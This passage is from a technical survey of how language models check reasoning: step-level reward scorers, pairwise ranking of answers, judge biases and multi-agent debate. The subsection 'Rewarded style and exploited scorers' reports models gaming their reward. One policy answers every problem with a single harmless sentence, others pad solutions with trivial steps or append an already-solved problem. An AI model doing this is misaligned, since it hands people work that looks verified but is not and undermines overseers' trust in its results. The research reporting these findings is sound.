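In an example with β = 1, a response has two steps. The reference model gives the first step a probability of 0.16 and the trained model gives it 0.288, a ratio of 1.8, so the step scores ln 1.8 = 0.59. For the second step, the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.18, so the ratio is 0.4 and the score is −0.92. The total is −0.33, which corresponds to a 42% chance that the answer is right. The second step is more likely to contain an error because its score is lower.

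When both models predict repeated text with near certainty, the ratio is close to 1 and the score is close to 0, so a step doesn't score well just because it is likely. The same text would raise an average log-probability.

The total could be divided among the steps in many ways, so the sum alone doesn't show that these particular scores mean anything. A further identity does. Imagine all the ways the reference model could finish the response after step i, and let Aᵢ be the average of exp(R/β) over them. Since exp(R/β) is the ratio of the two models' probabilities, weighting each continuation by its reference probability cancels the denominator for that continuation. The trained model's probabilities for all continuations add up to one, which leaves

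Aᵢ = p_trained(steps 1 to i) / p_ref(steps 1 to i)

rᵢ = β ln (Aᵢ / Aᵢ₋₁)

A step's score therefore measures how much the step improves the continuations' prospects, as predicted by R. It resembles the relative progress used by Zhao and colleagues, but doesn't require sampling the continuations. If training led R to reward a style that often accompanies right answers, the step scores reward that style too.

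PRIME, a training method by Cui and colleagues (2025), uses these scores to reward a model as it learns to solve problems. It keeps updating the scorer on the model's latest responses so that the scorer can follow changes in how the model writes, but each update still needs known final answers. Rahman and colleagues list PRIME's published average on six maths benchmarks as 43.6%. Their own model, rewarded only for correct final answers, averaged 43.9%. The two training set-ups differed, so these figures don't show how much the step scores contributed.

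Finding the exact error is harder without step labels. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter scorer on outcome labels by a different method and reports an average of 44.9 on ProcessBench. The scorer got 68.9 on the grade-school problems and 28.3 on the hardest competition set.

### Scorers that write out their checks

A discriminative scorer does the same small amount of computation for every step, however hard the step is to check. A *generative* scorer writes out its reasoning about the step before judging it. Its score is usually the probability the model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether the step is correct. This is P(True) applied to a single step, after some reasoning.

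Zhao and colleagues built GenPRM, a scorer that analyses each step in words, writes and runs a short program to test it, and reads the output before judging the step. Running the program provides an external check only of what the program tests, so it can confirm that 8 × 7 is 56 without showing that the problem called for multiplication. GenPRM can also check a step several times and average the scores. With this averaging, the 7-billion-parameter version beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a discriminative scorer about ten times its size, on ProcessBench.

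Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, show that such a scorer can be trained with few labels. They had QwQ-32B-Preview check solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 written checks whose verdicts matched the human labels at every step. These contained about 8,000 step labels, roughly 1% of those in PRM800K. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on them took 4.5 hours on a single GPU. A smaller version, ThinkPRM-14B, beat a discriminative scorer trained from the same base model on all of PRM800K.

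Much of the fine-tuning's effect was to make the models complete the check. When Khalifa and colleagues prompted reasoning models to check solutions without fine-tuning, the models often solved the problem afresh, looped until they ran out of tokens, or gave a verdict in an unreadable format. Changing a few words of the prompt moved F1 by up to 3 or 4 points. Fine-tuning raised the smallest model's F1 by over 70 points, but this gain reflects how badly the model followed instructions before, more than its skill at finding errors.

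A ThinkPRM check typically takes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Checking 64 candidate solutions therefore takes 64,000 to 320,000 tokens, which a system could otherwise use to sample more solutions for a majority vote. A discriminative scorer only has to read each solution once.

A person who relies on a written check can also read and verify its reasoning, which a bare score such as 0.97 doesn't allow. In one example from Khalifa and colleagues, ThinkPRM checks the claim that cutting a small cube from the corner of a block leaves its surface area unchanged. It writes that the cut removes three faces and exposes three new ones, and marks the step correct.

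### Specialised scorers against general models

General models can do the same job when prompted. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 process reward models with general models prompted to name the first wrong step. The models were tested on both ProcessBench and a new set of 3,595 solutions in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning, in which people had marked the first error. The table gives F1 for some of the models, with the nine science and logic scores averaged.

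| Checker | ProcessBench | Science and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| VersaPRM (8B, trained on several subjects) | 51.5 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 76.5 | 45.4 |
| GPT-5.5, without reasoning | 72.7 | 50.1 |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 81.0 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, with reasoning | 84.4 | 64.4 |

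The best specialised scorer comes close to the general models on maths and does better than GPT-5.5 without reasoning, but it falls far behind in science and logic. Part of the drop comes from harder material, since the general models' scores fall too and the solutions average 13.7 steps, versus 7.1 in ProcessBench. But the 72-billion-parameter scorer loses more than half of its F1, while Gemini 3.8 Flash loses about a quarter. Training on subjects other than maths helps, as VersaPRM does better than Qwen's 7-billion-parameter scorer on the new set despite doing much worse on maths.

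The two kinds of checker also fail differently. In flawed solutions from the new set, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B missed the first error 56.7% of the time and flagged an earlier, correct step 16.6% of the time. GPT-5.5 missed the first error only 18.1% of the time but flagged an earlier, correct step 41.7% of the time. The specialised scorers had the most trouble with errors of knowledge, such as a false statement about biology, probably because training on maths solutions teaches them little about such subjects. The four best missed 67% of these errors on average.

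Scores fall similarly on harder mathematics. On *Hard2Verify*, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.3 at finding the first error, compared with 69.7 for GPT-5. The weaker checkers failed by approving almost every step. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 on ProcessBench but 2.5 on Hard2Verify. Even a fairly strong open model accepted claims that were not fully justified. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a statement for a single input and then used it for all inputs, and the checker accepted this.

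Longer reasoning made checkers better on *Hard2Verify*. The F1 of gpt-oss-20B for judging individual steps rose from 59.7 at its lowest reasoning setting to 70.9 at its highest. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 checks at the lowest setting brought no meaningful gain. Rahman and colleagues, by contrast, found that voting improved the labels for easier problems. Voting corrects occasional mistakes, but not an error that every short check is likely to miss.

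### Combining the steps into one score

To choose between solutions, a system has to turn many step scores into one. The two most common rules multiply the scores or take the lowest, and they can prefer different traces:

| Trace | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty steps at 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| Ten steps at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Four steps at 0.99 and one at 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Multiplying the step scores ranks the five-step trace above the twenty-step one, while taking the minimum score reverses the order. If each score is a calibrated probability and errors are independent, the product is the chance that every step is right, so twenty steps at 0.95 have only a 36% chance of being flawless. But the product depends on how the text is split into steps. If the twenty-step trace were cut into ten longer steps and the scorer still gave each one 0.95, its product would rise to 0.60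 and it would rank narrowly above the five-step trace. The minimum doesn't penalize length in this way, but it gives the same score to a trace with one doubtful step and a trace with ten equally doubtful steps.

The rule for combining step scores also has to fit what the scores mean. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies the scores of models that classify steps as right or wrong, and takes the minimum for models with unbounded scores, including an implicit model. Multiplying implicit scores wouldn't make sense, because two bad steps at −2 and −3 would give +6. If a score instead estimates the chance of eventual success, the last step's score already reflects the earlier steps. A trace whose chances rise from 0.6 to 0.7 to 0.9 should score 0.9, but multiplying would reduce it to 0.38.

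If a trace is scored by its lowest-scoring step, one in which the model makes a mistake and then corrects it can rank below one with no visible mistake but a worse ending. This matters for reasoning models, which often revise their work as they write. Using the last step's score instead avoids penalizing the corrected mistake, but it also misses errors that happen not to affect the final answer.

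Step scores can also weight a majority vote, as token confidence does in DeepConf, and Khalifa and colleagues used them in this way.

### Rewarded style and exploited scorers

A good scorer should penalize errors but not rewording. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two open scorers, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, by altering solutions from ProcessBench. Rephrasing a solution lowered its score by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. Inserting a false assumption lowered the score from Qwen by 0.78 but the score from Skywork by only 0.15. When the researchers deleted the question the solution was meant to answer, the scores fell by just 0.07 and 0.20.

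Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100 tokens that would raise a smaller Skywork scorer's scores for flawed solutions when added at the end. The tokens raised the average score from 0.31 to 0.92 on eight solutions to problems not used in the search. Many of them were connecting words such as "Therefore". The attack barely changed the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model's scores and failed on Qwen's scorer.

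The weaknesses matter most when the scores become training rewards, because the model then learns whatever scores well. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME 2024, with step scores as its only reward. With the small Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never passed 4%. With Qwen's scorer, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero, because the model had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," a sentence whose lowest step score is perfect because it contains no error.

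The researchers had the Skywork-trained model's solutions to new problems rephrased to see what it had learned. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The same kind of rephrasing had hardly changed the scores of ordinary solutions, so a scorer can pass a test on ordinary text and still reward style once a model has trained against it.

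This was a severe test. The model was small and the problems were far too hard for it, so training had little real progress to reward. Rahman and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on more suitable problems and still met three kinds of exploitation. In the first, the model appended an unrelated problem that it had already solved, and the scorer judged that one instead. The second appeared with a reward that included the share of correct steps:

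reward = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × final verdict

A failed solution with four correct steps out of five earns a reward of 0.32. Splitting the same work into 19 correct steps and one wrong one raises the reward to 0.38, so the model learned to pad its solutions with trivial steps. Under a third reward, which divided each step's credit by the number of steps, the model learned to put the whole solution into one step.

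Format rules blocked the first trick, and using only the scorer's final verdict removed the incentive for the other two. The model then averaged 47.4% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 34.5% before reinforcement learning and 43.9% when it was rewarded for matching the known answer. Some of these benchmarks have only 30 problems, so the lead over training with known answers is uncertain. Other training methods combine step scores with self-certainty or teach a model to check its own proofs, as in DeepSeekMath-V2.

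Performance on ProcessBench did not predict which scorer would train the better model. The scorer that did not write explanations for its verdicts scored higher on the benchmark (67.5 against 65.7), but the model trained with it did worse, averaging 44.1%. The survey by Liu and colleagues finds the same mismatch more widely, concluding that step scores often beat outcome scores for choosing among solutions if the step labels are reliable, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is much less clear.

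### Step scorers and strong reasoning models

The 2026 results from Sun and colleagues suggest that a specialised scorer is no longer the best way to find errors when a strong reasoning model can do the checking. Liu and colleagues find that models that reason better tend to judge reasoning better, so each new general model is likely to be a better checker than the last, even without step labels.

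Training can strengthen a model's ability to check reasoning steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a model think, label each step of a solution, and then predict whether the final answer is right. Only the final prediction is rewarded, but the model also gets better at checking steps in its thinking. The argument for this method assumes that the correctness of the steps determines whether the answer is right. When a wrong step leads to a right answer, as when someone cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4, the reward favours a checker that approves the solution.

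It is less certain whether step scores improve strong models' answers. Most evidence that they help choose solutions comes from weak models. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* selects among solutions from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Khalifa and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model for their search experiments on MATH-500. A model that already solves most problems has less room to improve, and its remaining errors are harder to spot. On *Hard2Verify*, every checker caught a larger share of the errors in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions than in those of the two stronger models.

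Specialised scorers still need less computation. For systems that handle many requests, Liu and colleagues suggest a cascade in which a light scorer checks everything and passes only doubtful cases to a more compute-intensive model. This could save a good deal of computation on mathematics like that in ProcessBench. In science and logic, however, the best specialised scorer missed more than half of first errors, and those solutions might never reach the second model.

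## Ranking candidate answers by comparison

P(True) and step scorers evaluate one solution at a time. A system can also put two candidate answers in the same prompt and ask the model which is better. After enough comparisons, the system ranks all the candidates and returns the top one.

### What a second answer adds

A model that grades answers one at a time often gives full marks to any plausible answer. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming problem on which a small Qwen model gave the top score, 10 out of 10, to 12 of its own 16 solutions. The solution it selected was too slow for large inputs. When the model compared solutions in pairs, it selected one with a faster algorithm.

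A second answer can also show the model where to look for a mistake. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maths competition problem that asks for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfy certain equations. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B wrote 128 solutions. The right answer, 1/576, appeared in 45 of them, but 67 gave 576 because they assumed that all three numbers were greater than 1, so a majority vote would return the wrong answer.

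The model graded one of the wrong solutions alone 20 times and gave it 10 out of 10 in 19 of those trials. When it graded the same solution 20 times in random groups of four, it gave the solution a 1 or a 2 in 17 trials. In one group, three solutions had the answer 576 and only one had 1/576, but the disagreement led the model to check whether the numbers could be smaller than 1.

### From verdicts to a ranking

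The system samples several candidates, shows the model pairs of them, and runs each pair in both orders because the verdict may depend on which answer comes first. It then has to combine the verdicts. Counting wins is unfair if some candidates have been in more comparisons or faced stronger opponents. The *Bradley–Terry model* corrects for this by giving each candidate i a strength sᵢ such that

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

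The fitted strengths are those that make the observed verdicts most probable. Suppose the model compares A with B four times, twice in each order, and A wins three. It also compares B with C four times, and B wins three. B has four wins, A has three and C has one, but B was in twice as many comparisons as A or C. The fitted strengths are 9 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C, so A ranks first. The formula also predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time, although the model never compared them.

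A single strength score per candidate can't represent circular verdicts, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) found no such circles in 89% to 98% of the triples it checked.

Comparing every pair of n candidates takes n(n − 1)/2 calls, which becomes impractical as n grows. A knockout tournament takes n − 1 calls, because each match eliminates one candidate.

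| Schedule | Calls for 8 candidates | Calls for 128 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Grade each candidate once | 8 | 128 |
| Score random groups of four, one round | 2 | 32 |
| Knockout | 7 | 127 |
| Pivot tournament with two pivots | 21 | 381 |
| All pairs | 28 | 8,128 |

Running both orders doubles the numbers for the knockout and for all pairs, to 14 and 56 for eight candidates.

In a knockout, one wrong verdict can eliminate the best candidate. When a right solution faced a wrong one in Guan and Du's tests, the judges preferred the right one 78% to 92% of the time. If only one of eight candidates is right, it has to win three matches. At those rates, it would win all three 48% to 79% of the time, assuming errors are independent. The risk is smaller when several candidates are right.

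Other schedules use more calls on the leading candidates. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a pivot tournament, which first compares each candidate with two neighbours in a random ring, then compares every candidate with the leaders from that round. Singh and colleagues use a Swiss system, as in chess, which keeps pairing candidates with similar scores. Their model rates both solutions in a pair from 1 to 10, and a win by a wide margin counts for more.

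### Comparison tested against grading

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers both by grading each answer separately and by comparing the two directly. The study measured recovery, which is 0% for choosing at random and 100% for always choosing the better answer. Recovery was 21.1% with separate grades and 61.2% with direct comparison. Much of the difference came from ties, since GPT-5 gave both answers the same grade in 59.8% of pairs but left only 3.9% undecided when it compared them.

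The result reversed when the task was to choose among four answers, with the comparison method covering all six pairs. GPT-5's recovery was 79.8% with grading and 68.6% with comparison, and GPT-4.1-mini's was 26.2% and 12.3%. Comparison also used more than twice as many tokens. These tests had only 40 and 100 prompts, but they show that an advantage on pairs doesn't guarantee a better choice from a larger set.

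Singh and colleagues had models check their own solutions. With 64 calls in total to write and check solutions, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 33% on programming problems with grading and 45% with comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash, choosing among eight of its own fixes for real software bugs, resolved 28.3% of the bugs with grading and 33.3% with comparison.

Buvanesh and colleagues tested a stronger form of grading, which grades each candidate repeatedly and averages the scores. They compared methods using equal compute, with 128 candidates per problem. Their own method, SCORPIO, repeatedly divides the candidates into random groups of four and has the model score each group together. On maths and puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than that of the better of the other two methods, repeated grading and the Swiss system. On code, all three did about equally well. The baseline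 in the earlier study graded each solution only once, which may explain part of the advantage that study found on code.

Comparison can also do worse than grading on tasks with no right answer. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) used models to place texts on scales such as negativity. Scores given to each text separately tended to match human judgements better than Bradley–Terry scores, which are computed from pairwise comparisons.

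Comparison may magnify small differences of every kind, which would make these results easier to reconcile. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave four open models pairs of answers that followed a set of instructions equally well. When the models graded each answer separately, both answers got the same grade in 85% to 93% of pairs, but when the models compared the answers directly, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that such forced choices often changed when the comparison was repeated if the answers' average grades were almost equal. Forcing a choice helps if the model notices a real error, but otherwise the choice may depend on style or chance.

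Token probabilities can also break ties. Kwok and colleagues average all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using only the most likely one. In one example, a judge compared a right and a wrong attempt at a database task 100 times. Using the most likely score on a five-point scale, it preferred the right attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. With averaging and a 20-point scale, it had no ties, but it preferred the wrong attempt 23 times and the right one 77 times.

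### Gains over majority voting

Guan and Du run a knockout tournament among eight candidate answers. A model judges each match using five prompts, each on a different aspect, such as logical soundness. The table shows percentage accuracy when the same model wrote and judged the candidates. HLE is a set of multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

| Model and benchmark | Majority vote | Knockout |
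|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIME | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, HMMT | 37.6 | 38.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, HLE | 8.0 | 13.3 |
| GPT-5-mini, AIME | 53.3 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5-mini, HMMT | 25.8 | 35.5 |
| GPT-5-mini, HLE | 10.0 | 11.3 |

The knockout beat the vote every time, though Gemini's gain on HMMT is a single problem. Both methods used eight candidates, but the knockout also needed 70 extra calls for its seven matches, each judged with five prompts in two orders. If each call took as much computation as writing a solution, the vote could have used 78 samples for the same compute.

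The choice of prompts also mattered. When Guan and Du replaced the five aspects with five repeats of "which solution is better?", Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers less accurately than a majority vote did on all four benchmarks that had right answers. On HLE, Flash's choices scored 43.3%, while the majority vote scored 48.0%.

*When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) compares methods at equal compute, using a verifier that writes out its checks and grades each solution separately. With Llama-3.1-8B on competition maths, the verifier beat majority voting when both had the same number of solutions. At equal compute, voting did better on lower budgets, and the verifier needed eight times as much compute to match it. Voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions, and verification became the better use of compute only beyond that point. A pairwise verifier might do better,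 but Guan and Du's results don't establish that. Comparison is more clearly useful for code and open-ended writing, where voting is difficult.

### Position, length and self-preference

The order in which a model sees two answers can change which one it prefers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of pairs, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 did so for only 24%. Most inconsistent verdicts favoured the first answer. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%. These models are old, but *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) also found that reversing the order often changed verdicts on software tasks.

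The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders. Guan and Du accept a prompt's verdict only if it is the same both ways, and otherwise pick a winner at random. This removes the advantage of coming first, but it doesn't show which answer is better when the verdicts differ. If a judge always chose the first answer, every winner would be picked at random. The ring used by Kwok and colleagues places each candidate first once and second once, which balances the bias across the ring without running every pair twice.

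Longer answers also have an advantage. Tripathi and colleagues took the answer that a judge had rejected, had another model make it wordier, and asked the judge again. The judge's preference flipped in 35.2% of cases when it compared the answers and in 9.25% when it graded them. Assertive and flattering rewrites had similar effects. In the test with equally good answers, judges still tended to favour wordier answers when comparing, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore length.

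Dubois and colleagues (2024) correct for length by estimating what the verdict would have been if both answers were equally long. This raised the rank correlation between an automatic leaderboard and human votes from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction makes comparisons between models fairer, but it can't show whether the verdict on a particular pair of answers was right.

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own text. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher, but they considered the data too limited to be sure of a bias. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that the better a fine-tuned model recognised its own text, the more it preferred that text.

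When one model writes all the candidates, this preference gives none of them an obvious advantage. The greater danger is that the judge will choose answers containing mistakes it would make itself, and using a different model as the judge can reduce that risk. Buvanesh and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B choose among solutions by Qwen3.5-4B. Accuracy was 75.0% on competition maths and 71.6% on code, compared with 67.6% and 57.0% when Qwen judged its own solutions. GPT-OSS-20B is also more capable, so the gain doesn't come only from its independence. Gemma-4-E4B had about as much systematic error as Qwen on code but disagreed with it on 13.9% of pairs, so even judges of similar quality make partly different mistakes.

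### Verdicts as training data

A preference between two answers can also train a model. Liu and colleagues give the standard loss for a reward model, which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the scores R⁺ of the preferred answer and R⁻ of the rejected one:

loss = −ln [1 / (1 + exp(−(R⁺ − R⁻)))]

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the preferred answer scores 2 points higher.

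*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2024) used a model's own grades to create preference data. Meta's Llama 2 70B wrote several answers to each new prompt and graded them from 0 to 5. The best and worst answers formed a pair, and training made the model more likely to write the better one. The new model then repeated the process. Over three successive models, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. The answers also became more than twice as long, so part of the gain may be due to the judge favouring longer answers. Maths and logical reasoning improved little.

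Later work found that the gains tend to run out. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu et al., 2024) attributes this to training that improves the model's answers but not its judging. Wu and colleagues also had the model judge its own verdicts and trained it on the results, which raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate from 22.9% to 39.4%. *CREAM* (Wang et al., 2024) reports that gains in models with about 7 billion parameters can shrink after a few rounds, and suggests that this may be because errors in the preferences accumulate.

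Singh and colleagues avoid this dependence by using test cases to decide which programs are correct. They train one model to write programs and to score them in pairs, and they reward a score, from 0 to 1, only if it is within 0.2 of the true value. Without that limit, the model learned to score every program 0.5. When both programs in a pair were wrong, the model could also get rewards by writing empty programs that were easy to reject, so the researchers required at least one correct program in each pair. On three benchmarks, first-attempt accuracy was 2.7 to 8.7 points higher than when the model was trained only to write programs.

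### The limit set by the candidates

No ranking method can select a right answer that the model never sampled. If each sample has a 2% chance of being right, eight samples include a right answer only 15% of the time, so even a perfect judge would fail the other 85% of the time.

Real judges fall well short of this limit. Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 attempt each command-line task in Terminal-Bench V2 five times. A single attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time, and at least one of the five succeeded on 92.1% of tasks. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among the attempts, the success rate was 86.5%. In the tests by Buvanesh and colleagues, SCORPIO's accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 percentage points below the share of problems for which at least one of the 128 candidates was right.

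Repeating the comparisons corrects only some errors. If p is the probability that the model ranks a wrong answer above a right one, Buvanesh and colleagues split it into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance, which measures how much the ranking changes between runs. Suppose p is 0.3 for one pair and 0.7 for another. Averaging many scores usually pushes the first p towards 0 and the second towards 1, so the second pair is consistently ranked wrongly. After 20 rounds of SCORPIO, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error.

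Sampling more candidates raises the limit on accuracy but also gives the judge more wrong answers to reject. On programming problems, increasing the pool from 8 to 128 candidates improved the Swiss system's accuracy only modestly, and the gap below the limit grew from about 5 points to 11.

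## Debate between model instances

In a debate, other instances of a model can point out flaws that a model comparing two answers would have to find itself. The term covers two procedures. In *multi-agent debate*, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and then the system takes a majority vote. People use it to get a better answer from the same model. In *judged debate*, opponents argue before a judge who takes no part in the argument, so that a person or a weaker model can check a stronger one.

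### Voting before and after a debate

Because multi-agent debate ends in a vote, its gains could come from the vote alone. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared a vote among five agents' first answers with a vote after the agents had debated. The seven benchmarks included tests of arithmetic, grade-school maths, medicine and common sense. In some debates, each agent read all the others' answers. In others, each agent read only a few, or a central agent combined the answers. The table gives average accuracy.

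| Model | One answer | Best debate setting | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

The vote used five responses, while a debate with two rounds of revision used 15. Longer debates were less accurate. When every Qwen agent read all the other agents' responses, accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five.

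Qwen's gap between voting and debate comes entirely from arithmetic, where voting was right 99% of the time and the best debate setting 76%. On the other six benchmarks, both scored about 73%. For Llama, voting still led by 2.3 points when arithmetic was excluded. The results are therefore stronger evidence that debate adds little to voting than that it lowers accuracy. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model showed similar results on two benchmarks. However, debate scored higher than voting on medical questions, 84.2% to 82.4%, when the agents had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist.

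### The martingale result

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a simple model of belief. Each agent holds a weight for every possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent, including itself, that gave that answer.

Suppose five identical agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each has a 0.6 chance of being right. Of the five answers they read, three should be right on average and two wrong:

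expected belief after one round = (3 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 0.6

In a single round, four right answers would raise the belief to 0.7 and one right answer would lower it to 0.4, but these changes cancel out on average. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a *martingale*. An agent's belief is a martingale when it equals the average belief of the agents it reads, as it does for identical copies that all read one another.

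The final vote can get worse even though the average belief stays the same. In this example, a vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time, but under the model, a vote after one round of debate is right 66.7% of the time. The agents have all read the same five answers, so an unlucky first round pushes them all in the wrong direction, and their later votes can't correct it.

The theorem assumes that agents respond only to how many others gave each answer, so an agent that points out an arithmetic slip has no more influence than one that repeats it. The theorem therefore can't rule out that good arguments help. The evidence that real models behave as the theorem assumes is that the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round.

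Debate improves accuracy if agents are more likely to keep right answers than wrong ones. When Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop Qwen agents from abandoning a right answer, average accuracy rose as high as 83.6%. Without the key, they had agents keep or adopt the majority answer. Accuracy was then higher than in ordinary debate but reached only 76.3%, slightly below a plain vote without debate.

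### Confidence and diverse starting answers

The agents' own confidence could supply this bias towards right answers. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, extend the belief model by weighting each answer by the confidence attached to it. Take the same agent with weights of 3 and 2, and suppose it reads three right answers with a confidence of 0.8 and two wrong ones with 0.4:

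new belief = (3 + 3 × 0.8) / (5 + 3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.4) = 0.66

Belief in the right answer now rises from 0.6, but it would fall to 0.54 if the wrong answers had the higher confidence. Zhu and colleagues prove that this belief rises on average if more confident answers are more likely to be right.

Models often misstate their confidence, so one study used reinforcement learning to train them to give a calibrated score from 0 to 10 and to take account of the other agents' scores. This training needs labelled answers. The study also changed how a debate starts, by sampling ten answers from the model and picking five that include as many distinct answers as possible. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the chance that at least one of the five was right from 79% to 91%.

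The table gives accuracy averaged over the six benchmarks, using five agents and five turns.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Majority vote | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate with diverse starting answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Debate with both | 76.0% | 70.8% |

The full method beat the vote on all six benchmarks for both models, though sometimes by only 0.2 points. Diverse starting answers alone were less reliable, and they did about two points worse than voting on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. Choosing distinct answers discards information about how often each one appeared. If seven of ten samples give 12 and the other three all differ, the selected five contain only two 12s, and the agents have to work out which answer is best.

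The comparison favours the new method because diverse starts use ten samples while the vote uses five, and because the main comparison includes no plain vote among the trained models. Training for correctness alone, with diverse starts, gave 74.0% for Qwen and 70.0% for Llama, so the confidence reward seems to help. But the advantage over voting is small for a method that requires retraining the model.

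### Debating only when the model is unsure

A system can also use confidence to decide whether to hold a debate. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, start from two theories that seem to conflict. In the belief model above, debate among identical agents changes nothing on average. In the other theory, agents use one another's answers to work out what the question is about, so the rest can adopt a single right answer if it has strong support. Yoa and colleagues conclude that debate is worth the computation only when the first answer is doubtful and another agent is likely to have a better one.

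In the LASE method, one agent leads and answers first. The system checks only the tokens that state the final answer. If the least likely of these tokens is probable enough and no position has high entropy, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise, another agent argues against the answer and the leader revises it. If the leader's confidence is still too low, a supporting agent and then an expert agent can join.

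The researchers compared LASE with a vote among seven answers and with a debate in which three agents revised their answers over two rounds. Each cell shows accuracy, then average tokens per problem. The last row covers only problems of the highest difficulty.

| Model and benchmark | One answer | Vote | Debate | LASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MATH-500 | 80.0% / 700 | 86.4% / 5,200 | 74.8% / 11,800 | 87.2% / 1,100 |
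| GPT-4.1-mini, MATH-500 | 73.0% / 1,000 | 73.8% / 7,300 | 73.8% / 16,100 | 74.2% / 1,800 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, hardest problems | 79.8% / 1,600 | 84.7% / 11,700 | 86.4% / 29,100 | 86.6% / 2,600 |

On MATH-500, LASE beat the vote by four of the 500 problems with Gemini and two with GPT-4.1-mini. Its main advantage is that it reached about the same accuracy with roughly a fifth to a quarter of the tokens the vote used. The accuracy figures warrant some caution because GPT-4.1-mini scored higher on the hardest problems than on MATH-500, which includes easier ones. The program that read the answers may have missed some correct answers.

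The probability of an answer's least likely token identified doubtful answers. Across 2,000 responses, accuracy was 85.5% when this probability was at least 0.99 and 50.9% when it was below 0.5. But about one in seven of the most confident answers was still wrong, and a system that skips debate for these answers leaves those errors uncorrected.

### Arguing before a judge

Judged debate began as a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for their supervisors. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game in which two agents each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent said the most useful true thing. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

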